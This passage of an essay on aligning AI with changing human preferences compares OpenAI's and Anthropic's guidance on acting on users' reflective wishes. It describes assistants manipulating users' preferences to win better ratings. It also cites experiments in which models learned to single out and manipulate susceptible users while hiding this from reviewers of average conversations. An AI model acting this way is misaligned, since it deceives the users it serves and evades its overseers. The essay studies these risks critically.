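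Suppose a company trains an assistant to make Ana as satisfied as possible with her finances. She now prefers cautious saving, and if the assistant saves for her, she will rate her finances 6 out of 10. The assistant could instead spend months praising risky trading until she loves it and rates her finances 9, though today she would rate that life 2. If the company measures success by the ratings she gives afterward, the assistant does better by changing what she wants.

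The company could judge everything by what Ana wants today. That would rule out turning her into a trader, but it would also count against helping her enjoy cooking if she dislikes it now, and it would hold her to her present tastes for life. Or the company could allow only changes that every version of her would welcome, but then it would have to forbid much of what teachers and friends do, because some version of her would usually object. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change. Every definition either allowed influence that people would have reason to reject or was too cautious to be practical.

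Later experiments suggest that such influence can be selective. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, some models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. Someone inspecting average conversations could easily miss this.

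Kanwal and Tran collect evidence from psychology that people's preferences change when they are asked about them and when they choose. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent. After a difficult choice, they often come to value what they chose more and what they rejected less, especially if their initial preference was weak. Ana might therefore come to like whichever sum the assistant transferred, so her later approval would be poor evidence that the assistant had been right.

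An assistant can also influence what a person would want on reflection. A calm week wouldn't undo its influence on Ana. If it has shown her stories of bankrupt restaurateurs for a year, those stories will affect her reflection, and she may choose the 2,000 only because of them. The assistant could then predict her choice perfectly because it had shaped her. An accuracy test would not detect this, and a developer who rewarded accurate predictions would give the assistant an incentive to make its users more predictable.

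Researchers could test whether the assistant changes the choices it is meant to predict by giving it to a random half of a group of savers. A year later, they would ask both halves to reflect for a week on the same restaurant investment. If the users settled on investing 2,000 on average and the others 3,500, the assistant would have lowered the average by 1,500. This would not prove manipulation, because the users might have learned more about restaurants, but it would show that the assistant had partly shaped the choices it was predicting.

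This gives Ana's present request some protection that doesn't depend on its accuracy. An assistant that acts only on what she says has to persuade her openly before it can move her money, and she can at least argue with it. If it acts instead on its own forecast of what she would want on reflection, it can move her money without involving her at all. The protection is limited because an assistant can also influence what she asks for.

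Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should control influence itself, so that people's preferences develop in ways that remain coherent, grounded in evidence, protected against manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They are right to focus on influence, but endorsement on reflection cannot settle which influences are acceptable if those influences also shape the reflection. Treating the development of a person's preferences as something for a system to control is also uncomfortably close to what Mill objected to.

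### Norms instead of preferences

If an AI system can change both what Ana wants and what she would want on reflection, neither is a reliable guide for aligning it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the usual approach to alignment "preferentist" because it treats human values as preferences and good behaviour as satisfying them. They would instead align each system with standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. A system with a narrow task would follow the standards for that task, and a general assistant would follow an ideal of what a good assistant does.

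Human financial advisers have this kind of role. They are expected to explain the risks, disclose their own interests and carry out a client's lawful instructions once the client understands them. They are not expected to estimate what the client would want after a calm week and invest that sum. If these standards applied to Ana's assistant, it would warn her and transfer the 6,000. Its estimate of 2,000 would only help it decide what to warn her about, so it would not be discounting that estimate.

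Under the proposal, the weight given to an estimate of what someone would want on reflection depends on the role. A trustee who manages money for a child may refuse what the child asks for, while a doctor treating an unconscious patient has little to rely on except an estimate. The proposal thus explains why it looks wrong for all AI systems to discount the estimate by the same amount. It also deals with influence more directly than the preferentist approach, since "do not flatter a client into taking more risk" is a sensible standard for an adviser whether or not the client would come to like the risk.

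The standards are hard to specify. Li points out that even within a hospital, nurses may learn to stress holistic care and physicians accurate diagnosis. General-purpose assistants have no long professional tradition to draw on, and they act as adviser, secretary and friend in the same conversation. People who disagree about whether to serve a person's requests or her reflective wishes will probably also disagree about what makes a good assistant. Li also warns that leaving the standards to negotiation could favour groups better organised to take part.

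Few researchers have taken up the challenge. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most don't define values and instead rely heavily on preferences. But two of the largest AI developers have in effect written descriptions of the assistant's role.

### What the developers ask of their models

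On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that its models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as the instructions they receive. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values that now organise the text: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI describes supporting agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

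The new text deals with Ana's case almost directly. OpenAI tells its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more carefully (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For example, GPT can point out that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI warns that privately deciding what someone "really" wants would undermine their agency by substituting the model's judgement for theirs.

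This view gives less weight to what people would want on reflection out of respect for their own choices. The objection to substituting the model's judgement for theirs does not depend on the model being wrong, so better prediction would not remove it. GPT could tell Ana that she would probably settle on 2,000, but it should then transfer the amount she asks for. The estimate of her reflective wishes still matters because it determines when GPT should speak up. Mowshowitz reports that GPT is to check with users when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. Under this rule, GPT also needs more certainty before acting, since it should ask about a doubtful request first.

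OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself, so GPT is not to act on its own forecast of what the company would decide on reflection, either. OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives a reason for having models follow instructions even when some people might disagree with the result. The company values autonomy and intellectual freedom, and if it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very broad scale. This reason would apply even if predictions were perfect and each decision would turn out better, because it concerns how much power one company should have over many people's decisions.

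In Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret immediate desires "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several, while someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument rewritten. Claude should also serve the goals behind a request, so if it notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but need not fix them. These instructions are about finding out what the user means, so giving less weight to an inferred wish corrects for the chance that Claude has misread the user. The need for this correction shrinks as Claude gets better at interpreting people.

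The entry on autonomy, by contrast, says that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to do it the user's way. This would apply even if Claude were certain that its own method was better. By analogy, Claude should warn Ana and then transfer the 6,000, since her savings fall within her own life and purview.

Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing, without being paternalistic. That could favour overriding a user's choice, but their examples mostly concern what Claude says and offers. Claude might notice that a user is afraid of losing a job, or support a lonely person while showing that it cares about their having other people to turn to. They don't describe Claude quietly doing something other than what a competent user asked for in the user's own affairs. They do want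 Claude to be more cautious about requests to unlock behaviour it normally avoids than about requests to be more careful. Requiring stronger evidence before unlocking such behaviour would be useful even if Claude could predict Ana's wishes perfectly, because much of the danger is to other people or comes from users who lie about who they are.

Both developers therefore let an estimate of what someone would want on reflection guide what the model says more than what it does. OpenAI states a rule against treating the prediction as a decision, while Anthropic lists considerations and relies on Claude's judgement. OpenAI's rule gives Ana a clearer assurance, but Anthropic's approach leaves more room for cases such as the betting account at two in the morning. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so help little with difficult cases. The angry email is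 arguably one of these obvious examples, since most people would be grateful for a chance to reconsider it.

Some users may want more protection than either company provides by default. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change. If the guidance on agency is one of these defaults, Ana could ask GPT to hold her large transfers for a week, and the delay would be her own decision. GPT might not reliably keep to it, however, as OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.
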